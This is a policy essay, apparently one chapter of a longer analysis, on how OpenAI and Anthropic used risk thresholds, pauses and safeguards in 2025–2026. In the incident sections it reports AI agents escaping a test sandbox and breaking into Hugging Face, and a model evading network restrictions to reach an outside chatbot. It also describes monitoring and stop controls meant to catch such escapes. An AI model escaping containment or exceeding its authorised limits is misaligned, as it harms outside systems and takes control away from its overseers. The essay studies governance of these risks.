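OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and cut its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the lower levels had helped people see how close a model was to danger. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it is to "halt further development".

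OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm the lagging indicator, it would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it acted.

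*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the new version also allows OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

Lawmakers have since built on these documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but developers still choose most of the commitments in their frameworks and can revise them.

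AI developers also interpret their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the framework lists safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for that level. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods.

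### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to remove its promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the reason given in the new version, that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

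The argument has some force, because the developer that slows down alone does worst in the earlier two-developer example, and a cautious company that falls behind also loses influence over how others build AI. But companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety when the race is close, which is when Anthropic's new condition lets it continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* calls pausing fragile and points out that no independent body oversees it.

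Anthropic withdrew from pausing alone and, consistent with that position, called for a global pause in June 2026. Some of its own staff wanted it to go further. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

### Six declarations

The table lists the main occasions when Anthropic or OpenAI said that a model had reached a threshold, or that they could not rule this out. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's set of safeguards for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction.

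| Date | Threshold | Finding | Measure | Was it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **May 2025** | Anthropic, ASL-3 | Not ruled out | Tighter security and filters for Claude Opus 4 | Yes, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| **July 2025** | OpenAI, High in biology | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Extra safeguards for ChatGPT agent | Yes, at launch |
| **February 2026** | OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed |
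| **7 August 2026** | OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Not ruled out | Pause in some work on Astra | No, OpenAI was still building it |
| **1 September 2026** | The same | Reached | Astra released two days later, with limits on cyber use | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |
| **5 November 2026** | The same | Reached | GPT-6 Cyber released to vetted customers only | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |

The first four findings were precautionary, which is expected when the tests are easier than the dangerous task. OpenAI had time to prepare for the biology threshold. In June 2025, a month before it treated a model as High, it described the extra testing and security it was putting in place.

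Anthropic met its own deadline partly by changing the requirement. Eight days before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it amended its security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. A company that can change its standard just before it applies will rarely fail to meet it, though there may have been good reasons for this change, since insiders are very hard to stop.

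The table also leaves out every case where a company tested a model and judged it to be still below the threshold. Outsiders can rarely check those judgments. METR checked one of Anthropic's and had doubts about it.

### What "halt" meant for Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

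OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of new, stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August some training and testing met the new rules, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model broadly and published its *Safety overview* (2026).

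OpenAI arguably kept its promise, because the framework called for a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But *Path to Astra* describes the protections for only one model and gives no general Critical standard that an outsider could apply to the next. OpenAI's own leaders also decided that the protections were good enough. OpenAI had first set a Critical level for cybersecurity in December 2023, more than two and a half years before the alarm, but still had to build many of the controls after it.

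The delay produced better safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

By November OpenAI was releasing a model built for cybersecurity work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix, and to develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Such a tool greatly helps defenders if they can patch flaws faster than attackers find them. But 90 days earlier, OpenAI was supposed to halt development when a model reached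 "Critical", and it was now supplying a model with that rating to selected customers.

### The pauses after the incidents

OpenAI's longest pauses followed incidents. After its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to an August company post.

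OpenAI had anticipated part of the danger in April 2025, when it warned in its framework that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The framework required safeguards for High models in public release and large-scale internal use, but the July agents were taking part in a test. OpenAI acknowledges that its closest monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

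OpenAI then created a much narrower trigger. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

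Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Staff who took the full half hour to decide would still have had more than 29 hours to spare. This was an easy test because OpenAI had designed the system with that incident in mind. The system faced a harder test on 20 September, when another model in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. It flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

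OpenAI responded by stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also built a control that stops a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI has since begun training its most advanced models with no internet access. After July it had kept a few limited connections for purposes such as logging, but its own testing agents then found weaknesses in almost all of those services.

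On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Those tests measured how the model behaved, whereas the framework's thresholds measure what a model is able to do.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for each document to be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also announced, on 16 November, that four research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would begin to assess its models and safeguards from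 inside the company.

### Threshold or incident?

The next table sorts the main responses by what prompted them.

| Response | Main cause |
|---|---|
| **Safeguards for ASL-3 and High models, 2025–26** | Threshold |
| **Pause in some Astra work, August 2026** | Threshold |
| **Monitoring of all Astra use with tools, August 2026** | Threshold |
| **Stop to research runs with code or internet tools, July 2026** | Incident |
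| **Two-week pause in reinforcement learning** | Incident, though OpenAI also cites the threshold |
| **Hold on the largest training run** | Both |
| **11-day stop and training without internet access** | Incident |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra shelved** | Internal test of conduct |

Reaching a threshold mostly led to extra safeguards while work continued, whereas incidents led to broader stops. Their effects are hard to separate in August, because the Astra warning came less than a month after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said at the time that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That may be true, but nobody can tell whether the company would have slowed Astra as much if the July agents had stayed in their test environment.

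One clear advantage of the thresholds was that they prompted action on biology in 2025 before anyone had reported a disaster, whereas containment improved only after an attack on a real company. That attack did limited harm, but a developer that relies on incidents to reveal weak safeguards risks serious harm from the first one.

### What governments prepared

When OpenAI warned about Astra, the US government was still working out how to review powerful models before release. Axios reports that officials had briefed companies that week on a plan that did not define how great a national risk would justify a review. Companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would see the models. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

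Two agreements followed in late September. On the 25th, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. On the 29th, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as self-policing, since it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

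These agreements could shorten the response to a future emergency, because officials in Washington and Beijing would at least know whom to call. But press reports of the two agreements mention no level of AI ability at which either government must act. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, which would need no such trigger.

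24tv.ua, citing the broadcaster ERR, reports that OpenAI also runs drills for a catastrophic AI incident, including the political and public reaction. Executives at the largest developers reportedly consider a cyberattack on banks, the internet, power and water the most likely case, and some specialists think one could happen within 6 to 12 months. The report is second-hand and doesn't include the drills' findings. Drills help only if someone fixes the gaps they reveal, which Britain was slow to do after Exercise Cygnus.

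### Should a threshold trigger an automatic response?

AI policy researchers disagree about how firmly to commit in advance. Transformer describes a proposal by prominent researchers for a blueprint that matches conditions that might arise, such as a particular model ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Like Grace's fire alarm, a rule written early spares people from having to argue for caution when a product is finished and rivals are about to release theirs.

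Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as trip wires. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute a threshold's importance when a model reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to organise regular assessments and give people a shared vocabulary.

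They still want governments to re-examine any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks alone or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues also think security measures should take effect as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous ability, before the model's release. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether reaching a threshold should oblige somebody to take a particular action or only to review the plan.

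*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* uses the same history to argue for firmer rules. Someone listing triggers in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI systems appeared deceptive or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the essay argues that companies should pause now. A sceptic could answer that most of this behaviour appeared in experiments and did little harm, which suggests that the 2020 list would have stopped AI development too early. However, NASA similarly took reassurance from how little harm scorched O-rings had done before it lost the space shuttle Challenger.

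Events in 2025 and 2026 support Sarma and colleagues on the most drastic triggers. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to honour it in full. OpenAI replaced a halt with a partial pause, and within weeks of the alarm it said it would rewrite the framework. Each company could change its own rule when the rule became hard to follow. By contrast, the Colorado River states accepted their first cuts as written because they had agreed them with one another and the federal government, so none could revise the terms alone.

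Triggers worked better when they called for less disruptive actions. The ASL-3 and High thresholds led to new safeguards without halting either company's work, and critics would have found it harder to hold the companies accountable if they had only promised regular assessments without committing to act on them. The 30-minute rule requires even less, since pausing one run causes little disruption and staff can restart it. Under the cost-loss rule, such an action is worth taking on weak evidence, so there is little to gain from meeting first. Stopping a company's most valuable project is a much larger loss, and its leaders will look hard for a reason not to do it. A trigger for that probably needs somebody outside the company with the power to enforce it.
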